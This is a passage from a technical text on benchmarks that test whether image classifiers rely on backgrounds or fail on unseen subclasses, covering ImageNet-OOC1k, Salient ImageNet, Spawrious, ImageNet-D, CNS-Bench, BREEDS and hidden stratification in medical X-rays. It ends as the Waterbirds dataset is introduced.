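Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally did better on both backgrounds alone and composites. Accuracy on composites rose faster, and the background gap tended to shrink. Among five ImageNet-trained networks, the gap was 13.6 points for the least accurate and 7.8 for the most accurate, although ResNet-50, in the middle, had the smallest gap. Better networks get more information from the background but are also harder to mislead with it, so a high score on backgrounds alone is weak evidence that a classifier will fail when the background is wrong.

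### Increasing the mismatch by degrees

A random-class background may suit an object fairly well, like a leaf from an insect photograph behind a lizard, or not at all, like a concert stage behind a shark. ImageNet-9 averages over such cases. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) separated them with a dataset called ImageNet-OOC1k. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs and filled the holes with software, repeating the process where necessary until each scene passed inspection. This gave them 1,137 empty scenes. They also collected 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted objects from all 918 classes into 260 of the scenes, making 953,862 composites.

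They measured the distance between an object and a scene with the weights of trained classifiers. The last layer of a classifier has a list of weights u_i for each class i. To score that class, the classifier multiplies these weights by the features it has computed from the image and adds up the results. Two classes with similar weights therefore tend to score highly on the same images. For one classifier, the distance between classes i and j is

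d(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖),

which is 0 when the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Bersch and colleagues computed these distances for ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked all the classes by their distance from the object that had originally been in the scene. In a scene that once contained a hen, for example, other birds have low ranks.

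All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance increased. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the 25 nearest classes to the 25 farthest, with an average drop of 14.5. Both groups are composites, so the general loss of accuracy from pasting cancels out, as it does in the background gap.

#### Is the result circular?

Since the distances come from classifiers, they might predict classifiers' errors almost by definition. Suppose, as a simplification, that a composite's features are the sum of a part from the object and a part from the scene, and that the scene's part points in the direction of the weights of the class originally in the scene. The scene then adds an amount proportional to u_i · u_j to the score of the pasted object's class. If the weights have equal length, this amount shrinks as the distance grows, so errors should become more common.

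Bersch and colleagues checked whether the decline depended on using the same models to measure distance and accuracy. Eight of the 35 models had contributed weights to the distances, and their accuracy fell by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.3 points for the 21 models from unrelated families. When the researchers measured distance with a single classifier's weights, accuracy for seven of the eight contributors fell only 0.3 points more, on average, with their own weights than with those of others. Accuracy for the eighth, ResNet-101, fell by 24.3 points with its own weights and 10.9 with those of others, but the remaining models also declined steeply when distance was measured with ResNet-101's weights.

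Bersch and colleagues also took three networks that had learned their features without labels and trained one new layer on top of each to recognise the ImageNet classes. When they measured distance using these layers, average accuracy fell by 12.0 points. When they instead measured distance by comparing the classes' pictures directly, or by using the text of the class names or a dictionary's tree of categories, average accuracy fell at first but then rose at larger distances.

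These checks make it unlikely that the result is peculiar to the ten original classifiers. The simplified account above could still hold for classifiers in general, and the other measures suggest that the result depends on the directions classifiers use to tell classes apart. The distance therefore does not measure how strange a scene looks to a person, and Bersch and colleagues did not compare it with human judgements.

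#### Checks for pasting artefacts

The accuracy lost by pasting cancels out only if it is the same at every distance. It might differ if, for instance, objects at high ranks were smaller or had rougher outlines. Bersch and colleagues correlated 18 properties of the composites, including position, size and the shape of the cut-out, with the object's rank, and the largest correlation was 0.027. The area of the object's box could explain more of the decline than any other property, about 0.4 of the 14.5 points.

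They then used regression to adjust for position, size and the average difficulty of each scene and cut-out. The average decline shrank to 9.9 points but remained in every model. Adjusting for the difficulty of the cut-outs changed the slope most, so a tester should paste the same cut-outs at both ends of the scale wherever possible. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, also adjusting for sharp changes in brightness and colour at the object's edge hardly altered the result.

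Regression cannot remove a mismatch specific to one pairing of object and scene, such as an object lit from the left in a scene lit from the right. Bersch and colleagues also placed the objects at random, so a car may appear in the sky at any rank. The decline is good evidence that the kind of scene matters within a set of implausible pictures, but it may be larger or smaller for real objects in unusual places.

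#### Backgrounds that help

Accuracy declined with distance on average, but the effect varied widely between scenes. Bersch and colleagues computed the correlation between distance and accuracy for each of the 260 scenes. It was negative for 184 of them. For the other 76, accuracy tended to rise with distance, and for 25 of these the correlation was above 0.5. The scenes where accuracy fell steeply were mostly natural, while rooms, streets and other human surroundings more often showed a weak or opposite effect.

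Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes may create stronger expectations about what belongs in them than rooms, where many different things can appear. They did not test this explanation. Whatever the reason, a test that uses mostly forests and beaches may show a larger effect than one that uses mostly kitchens, so the scenes need to be chosen as carefully as the objects.

#### Errors after the object has been found

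A classifier may fail to detect a pasted object, or detect it and still give the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues looked for the second kind of error in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them into a final answer. In one of these, ViT-B/16, they applied the final classification layer to each of the 196 patches to see which class it predicted for each.

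In 14.1% of 75,000 composites, at least 20 patches favoured the correct class but the model's final answer was wrong. These composites make up about a third of the model's errors. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the model's top five answers, typically second. However, in most of the extra errors at larger distances, few or no patches favoured the correct class.

To test whether the correct answers were recoverable, Bersch and colleagues wrote a rule that swaps the model's top two answers when their scores are close, the two classes are far apart, and the patches favouring the second answer form a tighter cluster. The rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but they had chosen its thresholds on the same images. With the same thresholds, it raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers. The experiment shows that some of the lost information is still in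 the network, though it does not establish why the final answer is wrong.

### Adding noise around the object

A tester can avoid cut edges and odd positions by leaving the object in place and adding noise to everything else. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, did this for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. As in *Spuriosity Rankings*, annotators sorted a network's learned features into object features and shortcuts. For the object features, maps of where the network responded served as a mask c, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. The test image is then

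x* = x + σz(1 − c),

where x is the original image, z is random noise and σ, which sets the strength of the noise, is 0.25. Singla and colleagues call the accuracy on these images core accuracy. They also added noise to the object instead of its surroundings, and call the resulting accuracy spurious accuracy.

A model that tolerates noise well will score highly on both tests, whatever it relies on. To allow for this, Singla and colleagues divided the difference between the two accuracies by the largest difference possible for a model with the same average:

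relative core sensitivity = (A_core − A_spurious) / (2 min(Ā, 1 − Ā)),

where Ā is the average of the two accuracies. For a ResNet-50 that they trained in the standard way, core accuracy was 52.0% and spurious accuracy 12.1%, which gives 0.399/0.641 ≈ 0.62. A higher value means that noise on the object does more damage than noise around it.

Among 42 pretrained models, average sensitivity was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 had nearly the same ordinary accuracy but differed by 9.23 points in core accuracy. Transformer versions of CLIP had the lowest sensitivity, even though CLIP had done far better than an older network on ObjectNet, so a model can evidently do badly on one background test and well on another.

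Singla and colleagues reason that adding noise to a region should have no effect if a model does not use that region. This may not hold, because noise also adds something new to the image, which may look like fur or gravel and mislead a classifier that had ignored the original background. A tester can check for this by adding the same noise to a plain grey background around a cut-out object. If accuracy falls as much as it did on the photographs, the fall is weak evidence that the classifier relies on scenery. Since noise of this strength leaves much of the background visible, a small fall does not prove that a classifier ignores the background.

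The masks cause further uncertainty because they follow a network's responses instead of the object's outline, and often cover only part of the object. Singla and colleagues therefore enlarged them, which protects more of the object but also some of the background next to it. If a mask misses a dog's legs, the noise covers them and the test counts the resulting errors as reliance on context. Annotators found that 96.48% of the maps for object features marked the same visual feature across images, but only 86.83% of the maps for shortcuts did. This is partly why Singla and colleagues defined the surroundings as everything outside the object mask instead of using the shortcut maps directly.

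### Generating the whole picture

A text-to-image model can draw an object and its background together from a written description. The image has no cut edges, and the lighting and scale often look natural. But the tester can't count on getting the same object on two backgrounds, because the model may change the object or even leave it out when the description changes.

#### Dogs on controlled backgrounds

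*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) contains about 152,000 pictures of bulldogs, dachshunds, labradors and corgis on six backgrounds, made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The text prompts also varied the dog's fur and pose and the time of day. The dataset pairs breeds with backgrounds in two ways, each at three levels of difficulty. The table shows the hardest level of each.

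| Breed | One-to-one: training | One-to-one: test | Many-to-many: training | Many-to-many: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | jungle, some beach | mountain | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Dachshund | mountain, some beach | snow | beach, snow | desert, mountain |
| Labrador | snow, some beach | desert | mountain, desert | beach, snow |
| Corgi | desert, some beach | jungle | mountain, desert | beach, snow |

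In the one-to-one design, each breed appears in training mostly on its own main background and in a few pictures on a beach. The main background accounts for 97% of a breed's pictures in one part of the training set and 87% in the other. In the many-to-many design, each of two pairs of breeds shares two backgrounds in training, and the pairs swap backgrounds in the test. In both designs, a classifier that used only the background would get every test picture wrong.

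A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 71.3% on the one-to-one test and 58.7% on the many-to-many test, although its ordinary accuracy was 98–99%. Its errors suggest that it relied on the background. On the one-to-one test, its most common mistake was to call a dachshund in the snow a labrador, the breed that usually appeared in snow during training. A general weakness on unfamiliar pictures would not favour this mistake, so it helps testers to check which wrong answers a classifier gives.

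The labels need checking because the generator sometimes left out part of the description. Lynch and colleagues ran a captioning program on each picture and kept only those whose captions contained keywords such as "dog". *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that an image segmentation model failed to find a dog in less than 0.1% of the pictures, mostly where the dog was tiny. Neither check confirms the breed. The high ordinary accuracy in the many-to-many design is indirect evidence that the breeds are correct, since bulldogs and dachshunds share their training backgrounds and a classifier could tell them apart only by the dogs. But it does not show that a generated corgi keeps all the features of a corgi when the background changes from desert to snow.

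*Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to change the background while keeping the dog the same. A detector and a segmentation model locate the dog in each Spawrious picture. A background chosen without regard to breed then replaces the original, while the dog's pixels, position and pose stay unchanged. The new backgrounds come from other pictures in the set, with their dogs removed. The detector runs again to find any remaining part of a dog or other animal, which could otherwise count as evidence for the wrong breed. Compositing brings back the problem of cut edges, but a tester who uses both the generated pictures and these composites can see whether the result depends on either method.

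The difficulty levels are also specific to the classifiers Lynch and colleagues used. They chose the levels based on how well a classifier with standard training performed, and they give no theoretical reason why one arrangement should be harder than another. In the many-to-many tests, ResNet-18, a smaller network, was less accurate on the "hard" version (47.0%) than on the "medium" one (51.4%), but ResNet-50 was more accurate on the "hard" version (58.7%) than on the "medium" one (53.1%).

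#### Keeping only the pictures that fooled other models

Selection has a much larger effect in *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers generated pictures of the 113 categories that ImageNet and ObjectNet share, using 468 backgrounds and descriptions such as "a backpack in the wheat field". Other pictures varied the object's texture or material. A version of CLIP correctly classified 95.79% of the pictures with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.64% of ImageNet's test images. Unusual backgrounds evidently did not make the generated pictures hard in general, perhaps because the generator tends to draw large, typical objects.

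Zhang and colleagues then kept only the pictures that four models, including this version of CLIP, all misclassified. After people checked them, 3,764 pictures with varied backgrounds remained. ResNet-101, which was not one of the four, scored 67.66% on ImageNet and 12.38% on these pictures. Multimodal models such as MiniGPT-4, which chose between two labels for each picture, had smaller drops in accuracy.

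The 55-point fall does not measure the effect of a new background, because the test contains only pictures that all four models got wrong. Given CLIP's score, at most 4.2% of the background pictures could have passed the selection. The selected pictures are useful for finding errors that many models share, but accuracy on the full set before selection gives a better estimate of the background's effect. The selection also makes comparisons between models uneven, since a network that resembles one of the four is likely to share more of its mistakes.

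Selection also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 1% of the generated pictures do not show the described object, so all four models get them "wrong", and that 4% of all the pictures pass the selection. A quarter of the selected pictures would then have wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues had 679 online workers check the pictures, with 91.09% agreement. Workers could accept a picture if they recognised the object or if it could serve the same function as the labelled category. The second condition may let in an object that looks like something else, and a classifier that names what it looks like would then be marked wrong.

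#### Making the change gradual

Most generated tests compare pictures with and without a given setting. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, instead increased each change step by step, for example from a little snow to a great deal. For each ImageNet class and each change, they trained a small set of adjustments to the generator's weights:

θ* = θ + sθ_change,

where θ is the original weights, θ_change is the adjustments and s is the strength of the change. An image generator of this type starts from noise and refines it in many steps, and the early steps settle the layout. Dünkel and colleagues applied the adjustments only in the later steps, so the object mostly keeps its shape and position as s increases.

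The published set has 14 changes of weather or style, each at five levels. A tester can find the lowest level at which a classifier gets a given picture wrong, which Dünkel and colleagues call its failure point. This is more informative than one average, because a classifier that fails in light snow may have the same overall score as one that fails only in deep snow. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers varied with the level and type of change. But these changes are rarely confined to the background. Snow also covers the object and alters the light, so the design is more useful as a model for grading a background test than as a background test itself.

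Generated pictures differ from photographs even before any change is made to them. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 68% of ordinary pictures from the generator, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues adapted the generator to ImageNet's style. The correct baseline for a snowy generated picture is therefore the same generated picture without snow, because a comparison with photographs would mix the effect of the snow with the effect of the generator.

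A strong adjustment can also destroy the object, leaving no correct answer. To remove such pictures, Dünkel and colleagues compared each one with its description and with its unchanged version, using two networks that had not been trained on ImageNet. On pictures that people had labelled, this filter removed 88% of those that had lost the object and 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter based only on CLIP's match between picture and description removed 90% of those that had lost the object, but also 36% of the good ones.

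Suppose that 200 of 1,000 snowy pictures have lost their object. The better filter would keep 704 good pictures and 24 bad ones, and the simpler filter 512 good and 20 bad. The share of bad pictures is similar, but the good pictures the simpler filter discards tend to be hard to classify. In the experiments of Dünkel and colleagues, the simpler filter made the classifier's fall in accuracy look too small, while using no filter made it look too large. A tester should therefore have people label a sample at every level of change and compare the classifier's accuracy on that sample with its accuracy on the filtered pictures.

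## Testing on breeds and other subclasses left out of training

Pasting a dog onto a beach tests a classifier on a new background, but the breed is still one it saw in training. Testing whether the classifier has learned "dog" or only those breeds requires images of breeds left out of training. The classifier only has to label these images "dog", without naming the breed.

### How BREEDS divides ImageNet

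This kind of test needs subclass labels, which most datasets lack. For BREEDS, Santurkar and colleagues got them from ImageNet, where many of the 1,000 classes are as narrow as a single dog breed. They grouped similar classes into superclasses, kept the original classes as subclasses, and trained networks to name only the superclass. All the photographs come from ImageNet, so differences between collections can explain little of a fall in accuracy.

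ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Things with related meanings do not always look alike. For example, an umbrella and a roof are both under "covering" in WordNet. Some branches are also more detailed than others, and the one for "dog" is 25 times larger than the one for "cat". Some entries have several parents, which makes superclasses overlap. In an earlier grouping that other researchers built automatically from WordNet, "covering" and "commodity" shared 49 ImageNet classes, so a picture of a bow tie had two correct answers.

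Santurkar and colleagues repaired the hierarchy by hand. They deleted abstract entries such as "covering", moved others so that "dog", "cat" and "flower" were at the same level, and gave every entry a single parent. They also dropped ImageNet classes that did not fit. The tester chooses a part of the tree and a level, and every entry at that level becomes a superclass. A program then draws the same number of subclasses at random from each superclass, skipping superclasses that have too few, and assigns half of them to training and half to the test. Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way.

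| Task | Part of the tree | Superclasses | Subclasses in each | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | everything | 13 | 20 | bird, furniture |
| Entity-30 | everything | 30 | 8 | insect, building |
| Living-17 | living things | 17 | 4 | dog, bear |
| Non-living-26 | non-living things | 26 | 4 | fence, ball |

For "dog" in Living-17, the program selected the bloodhound, Pekinese, Great Pyrenees and papillon, and assigned the first two to training. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) lists 39,780 training images, 4,420 validation images and 1,700 test images for this task. That is 1,300 images per subclass for training and validation combined, and 50 for testing. A network learns "dog" from about 2,600 pictures of bloodhounds and Pekineses. Its ordinary accuracy on dogs is measured on 100 other pictures of these breeds,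 and its shifted accuracy on 100 pictures of the Great Pyrenees and papillon.

The Great Pyrenees is a large white dog, and the training images for "fox" include Arctic foxes. If a network often mistakes the Great Pyrenees for a fox, it may be relying on white fur.

### What people and networks score

The annotators were not given class names, because anyone who read the word "dog" would not need examples. Each annotator saw 20 training images from each of two unnamed superclasses and sorted 12 new images between the two. Three annotators did each sorting task, and every superclass was paired with three others chosen at random. In a control version, the new images showed the same subclasses as the examples. Accuracy on the unseen subclasses was within the margin of error of accuracy on the seen ones for Entity-30 and Living-17, and slightly lower for the other two tasks.

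The best network, DenseNet-121, did better than the annotators on seen subclasses when it had the same two options, but worse on unseen ones. This comparison is not entirely fair to the network, because people already know what dogs are and will recognise them in pictures of bloodhounds and Pekineses even if the word "dog" is hidden. The human baseline is good evidence that the pictures contain enough information to find the right superclass, but it does not show that people could learn the superclass from the same few subclasses.

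The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 with standard training. The last column is explained further below.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Shifted accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% |

Accuracy fell by 29 to 46 percentage points. Across all the networks tested, Santurkar and colleagues report falls of more than 30% in most cases. Accuracy on Living-17 was still well above the 6% or so expected from guessing, so the network had learned a good deal that carries over to new subclasses. The fall varied widely between superclasses. The four tasks are hard to compare because they differ in the number of answers, the amount of training data and the breadth of the superclasses.

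The published 95% confidence interval for the Living-17 score is about ±2.4 points, which is what 1,700 independent images would give. It does not account for the choice of subclasses, and the test contains only 34 unseen ones. If accuracy varies between subclasses with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√34 ≈ 5.1 points and the interval is about ±10. A tester making a claim about unseen animals in general should resample whole subclasses, just as a tester of camera traps should resample whole cameras.

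Santurkar and colleagues also tried training methods that make networks less sensitive to other changes. Adversarial training uses images with tiny alterations chosen to cause errors. Erase noise blanks out a random rectangle in some training images. Both methods sometimes raised relative accuracy (shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy), but never by more than a few points. With erase noise, for example, ResNet-18's shifted accuracy on Living-17 went from 58.2% to 59.6%, well within the margin of error. Mild adversarial training raised ResNet-50's score on Entity-13 from 62.5% to 63.0% but lowered it on Living-17 from 58.2% to 56.0%.

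Training on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings, which makes texture less useful, reduced ResNet-18's shifted accuracy on Living-17 to 44.0%. Its ordinary accuracy fell too, but by a smaller proportion. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that texture may be an important feature for recognising new subclasses.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network might fail on papillons because its features do not distinguish them from other animals, or because its last layer combines adequate features badly. To find out which, Santurkar and colleagues froze every layer except the last and retrained that layer on labelled images of the held-out subclasses. They then tested the network on other images of the same subclasses.

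On Living-17, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 58.2% to 86.0%. The share of the original fall that retraining recovered is

(86.0 − 58.2) / (92.4 − 58.2) ≈ 0.81.

The corresponding shares are about 0.58 for Entity-13, 0.69 for Entity-30 and 0.75 for Non-living-26. The network's features therefore contained much of the information needed to sort the new subclasses, although the original last layer did not use it correctly. But networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained from the start on the held-out subclasses did better than the retrained ones, so some useful information was missing or was in a form that a single layer could not use.

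This result does not prove that the network had learned a general concept of "dog". The new last layer trained on many labelled papillons, so it could have learned them as a separate kind of dog, or learned the backgrounds on which they usually appear. Entity-13 has ten held-out subclasses per superclass, so a stricter experiment could retrain the layer on five and test it on the other five. Retraining the last layer of an untrained network would show how much accuracy the new labels can produce on their own. Santurkar and colleagues also chose the learning rate for this step by accuracy on the test images, which probably makes the recovery look slightly larger than it is.

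They report that retraining helped adversarially trained networks more than others, but in their figures this depends on the network. After mild adversarial training and retraining, ResNet-50 scored higher than the standard version on all four tasks (87.2% compared with 86.0% on Living-17, for example), but the smaller ResNet-18 scored lower on all four.

### Choices that change the score

#### How the subclasses are split

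Besides the random splits, Santurkar and colleagues made easier ones, in which the seen and unseen subclasses are close relatives in the hierarchy, and harder ones, in which they come from separate branches. Accuracy on the seen subclasses hardly changed from split to split, but accuracy on the unseen ones varied a great deal and was lowest on the hardest splits. After retraining the last layer, the networks did about equally well on all the splits. A score on unseen subclasses depends on the split as well as on the network. With four subclasses there are six ways to choose two for training, so a tester can try several and publish the range.

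A random split can also be hard by accident. In Living-17, the training bears are the sloth bear and the American black bear, and the test bears are the brown bear and the polar bear. Both training bears are usually dark, so a network could learn that bears are dark animals. Polar bears also tend to appear on ice and snow, so an error on one may come from the background. The tester could check this by pasting cut-out polar bears onto backgrounds from the training bears' pictures and, for comparison, onto snow.

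#### Whether the superclass makes visual sense

The annotators did better on BREEDS than on groupings taken directly from WordNet, even for seen subclasses, so the repairs helped. Some superclasses are still odd. In Non-living-26, a network learns "car" from racing cars and the Ford Model T, and "truck" from fire engines and pickups, and must classify an ambulance as a car. Torralba and Efros warned about cases like this, in which the training images do not fairly represent what the label covers. In Entity-30, a network learns "fruit" from strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and apples, and the test images of "fruit" include acorns and corn.

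The name of a superclass can also be misleading. ImageNet has so many dog breeds that a random draw of carnivores is likely to contain mostly dogs. In Entity-30, seven of the eight "carnivore" subclasses are dogs and the other is a ferret, so a good score on that class is weak evidence that a network can recognise an unfamiliar bear or cat as a carnivore. It helps to read the list of subclasses before looking at the scores.

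#### How many subclasses the training images contain

Santurkar and colleagues gave every superclass in a task the same number of training subclasses. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, used 25 broad ImageNet categories whose numbers of training subclasses varied widely. Their network trained on 117 kinds of dog, and its accuracy on dogs fell only from 98.7% to 96.0% when it was tested on new breeds. For big cats, with three kinds in training, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 5.3% on new kinds. Random guessing would give 4%.

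That comparison alone does not prove that the number of subclasses matters. The dog category also had far more training images, and an unseen dog breed is more likely to resemble one of 117 seen breeds. "Cat" was a separate category in the same task, so a network may have confused unseen big cats with other cats. Su and colleagues therefore kept the number of images per category fixed and changed only the number of subclasses. Accuracy on unseen subclasses was 26.1% with one training subclass, 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. Accuracy on seen subclasses was 79.8% with one training subclass and about 85–86% with two to four.

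The rise from 26.1% to 44.4% is large, though the figures come from single training runs and four breeds is still a small number. A developer limited to 3,000 dog pictures will probably get a classifier that handles unfamiliar dogs better if the pictures cover several breeds instead of one. The gain also depends on which breeds the developer adds, since another terrier may contribute little if the training images already include three terrier breeds.

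Results on photographs from iNaturalist fit the same pattern. Su and colleagues trained networks on 3,427 species to identify which of 25 biological orders each belonged to, then tested them on 3,427 other species. Accuracy fell by only 7 to 13 points, compared with 29 to 40 on the other datasets. An average order had about 137 species in training, so many of the unseen species probably had close relatives among them. The experiment does not separate the effect of training on more species from the effect of training on more closely related ones. A tester can separate these effects by scoring unseen species according to whether the training images include the same genus, the same family or only the same order.

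Choosing very few training images at random can accidentally change the number of subclasses in the training set. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses Living-17 and Entity-30 with random samples of four, eight or sixteen images. If a tester draws four "dog" images at random from the two training breeds in Living-17, the chance that all four show the same breed is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5%. The tester should record which subclasses each sample contains, or draw equally from all of them.

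### Newer networks on the same tasks

Networks designed after BREEDS have not done clearly better when trained on the same images. Su and colleagues trained five designs from scratch, because a network pretrained on ImageNet may already have seen the held-out breeds. On Living-17, their ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 89.2% on familiar breeds to 56.8% on held-out ones, close to the 2020 result. ConvNeXt-T, a 2022 design, fell from 89.4% to 57.3%, and a vision transformer fell from 79.8% to 42.5%. The transformer's lower accuracy on familiar breeds suggests that it also had trouble learning from so few images.

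Generative classifiers have shown some improvement. A standard classifier learns to choose between labels, whereas a generative classifier learns what images with each label look like and picks the label that best accounts for a new image. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes generative classifiers built from diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, and trained from scratch on Living-17 and Entity-30. They had higher shifted accuracy than the original BREEDS networks with similar ordinary accuracy, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. Differences in training could account for part of this advantage, because the results for the standard networks came from the 2020 paper.

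*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds other changes to the four tasks by using newly collected and artificially corrupted versions of ImageNet. It tests networks separately on seen and unseen subclasses within each version. If the original test images are included, a tester gets four scores for each added change, one for each combination of seen or unseen subclasses and original or changed images. The tester can then check whether blur, for example, harms recognition of unseen breeds more than recognition of familiar ones.

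#### Confidence on unseen subclasses

A classifier also gives a confidence for each answer. If these confidences are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Su and colleagues found that confidence fell much less than accuracy on unseen subclasses. On Living-17, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 32.4 points, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%.

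To check whether any fall in accuracy would produce this result, they added blur, noise and other corruption to pictures of seen subclasses. Corruption that reduced accuracy as much as the new subclasses did lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the new subclasses. Adjusting the confidence scores using pictures of seen subclasses helped only partly, reducing the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy on the unseen subclasses in Living-17 from 27.6 to 19.6 points. A user therefore can't rely on low confidence as a warning that a dog is of an unfamiliar breed, and a test on unseen subclasses should measure confidence as well as accuracy.

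### New subclasses are not new classes

A network trained on the 17 animal classes of Living-17 can correctly label a papillon as a dog, but none of its classes fits a giraffe, and ideally it would report that. Many methods try to detect images that belong to none of the training classes, and Su and colleagues tested whether three of them also detect unseen subclasses. The simplest flags images on which the classifier has low confidence. With its threshold set to flag 5% of images of seen subclasses, it flagged only 12–16% of images of unseen subclasses on the three ImageNet-based tasks. Another method, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes, did slightly worse than guessing.

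Zero-shot learning is a different task, in which the classifier must name a class that had no training images, usually from a description in words. A network that scores well on unseen dog breeds may not be able to do this, because it was trained on images labelled "dog".

Some papers use BREEDS to test whether a network can name the subclass. *Fine-grained Angular Contrastive Learning with Coarse Labels* (Bukchin, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on superclass labels only, then gave them one labelled example of each subclass and tested whether they could name the subclasses of other images. Its method, ANCOR, rewards a network for both grouping all dogs together and telling individual dog pictures apart. ANCOR scored 45.1% when choosing among all 68 Living-17 subclasses. The better of two baselines trained only to name superclasses scored 37.4%, and a network trained with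 subclass labels scored 59.0%.

ANCOR's training images included all 68 subclasses, though without their names, so these scores do not measure accuracy on unseen breeds in the BREEDS sense. In a separate experiment, Bukchin and colleagues left the test subclasses out of the training images, using the easier and harder Living-17 splits. ANCOR scored 47.5% on the easier split and 40.7% on the harder one, compared with 43.1% and 36.7% for the baseline. These figures are not comparable with the 45.1%, because the networks had half as much training data and fewer subclasses to choose from.

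Training a network to answer "dog" for every breed rewards it for giving all dogs similar features, so it can become worse at telling breeds apart as it learns to recognise them all as dogs. One of their baselines put 81.4% of images in the right superclass. When it had to choose among the four subclasses of a single superclass, it was right only 37.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After four times as much training, its score with all 68 subclasses as possible answers fell from 33.8% to 29.1%.

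### Subclasses that nobody has labelled

BREEDS works because ImageNet's labels identify the subclasses. Medical datasets often have only a broad label such as "abnormal", and a classifier may fail on one kind of abnormality while its average performance stays high. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call such unrecognised subclasses hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Unlike the held-out breeds in BREEDS, these subclasses may well appear in the training data, but they are often rare, hard to see or badly labelled.

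The clearest of their examples is a network that detects pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed the network's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not, and measured the network's AUC for each group. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random image with the condition a higher score than a random image without it. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain, 0.77 for cases without one, and 0.87 overall.

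The network did worst on the patients who needed it most, since those with a drain are already receiving treatment. The drain is a shortcut, and about 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one, so these cases dominated the average. If both kinds of case are compared with the same images of people without the condition, the overall AUC is

AUC = Σ w_k AUC_k,

where w_k is the share of cases in subclass k. This gives 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91. The published 0.87 is lower, so some of these figures probably come from slightly different sets of images. The gap between the two kinds of case is much larger than this discrepancy.

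Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden subclasses. The first is to list the important subclasses in advance and label them in the test set. On X-rays of hip fractures, this showed that a network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. There were just 38 subtle fractures, so the difference amounts to a few patients. This method will also miss any subclass that nobody thinks to list.

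The second way is to have an expert look through the errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the chest drains. This can reveal something nobody expected, but the expert may overlook a rare subclass that produces only a few errors.

The third is to have a program group images with similar features, then compare the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, cases with drains made up 84% of the group with few errors and 17% of the group with many. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method did not separate the known subclasses well. Training on broad labels may cause such failures, because it tends to give the subclasses similar features, as Bukchin and colleagues found with animals. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises a similar objection to methods that search for failures by grouping a network's features.

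A low score on a subclass can also come from wrong labels. In the bone and joint X-rays, the network's AUC was 0.76 for degenerative joint disease and 0.91 overall. But only 60% of the images with that disease were labelled abnormal, so the test counted some correct answers as errors. An expert should check the labels in a low-scoring subclass before anyone attributes the score to the network.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises testers to evaluate each relevant subset separately, including different patient groups and scanners, and to make sure the test set includes the information needed to identify them. This information is easiest to record while collecting the images. Existing records may not be enough. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the failures that matter to doctors do not always follow the categories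 developers have recorded. A hospital's records might list a patient's age and the scanner used but not whether a chest drain was in place, so someone still has to look at the images.

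## Scoring the rarest combinations and checking claimed remedies

The pneumothorax detector scored well on average because most of its test cases had a chest drain. Average accuracy can also hide a classifier's reliance on the background, as it did for the rule that told cows from camels by the ground alone. Testers therefore score each combination of label and context separately and report the lowest score, called worst-group accuracy. Developers also cite this score when they claim that a new training method removes a shortcut.

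### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds to study this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background.

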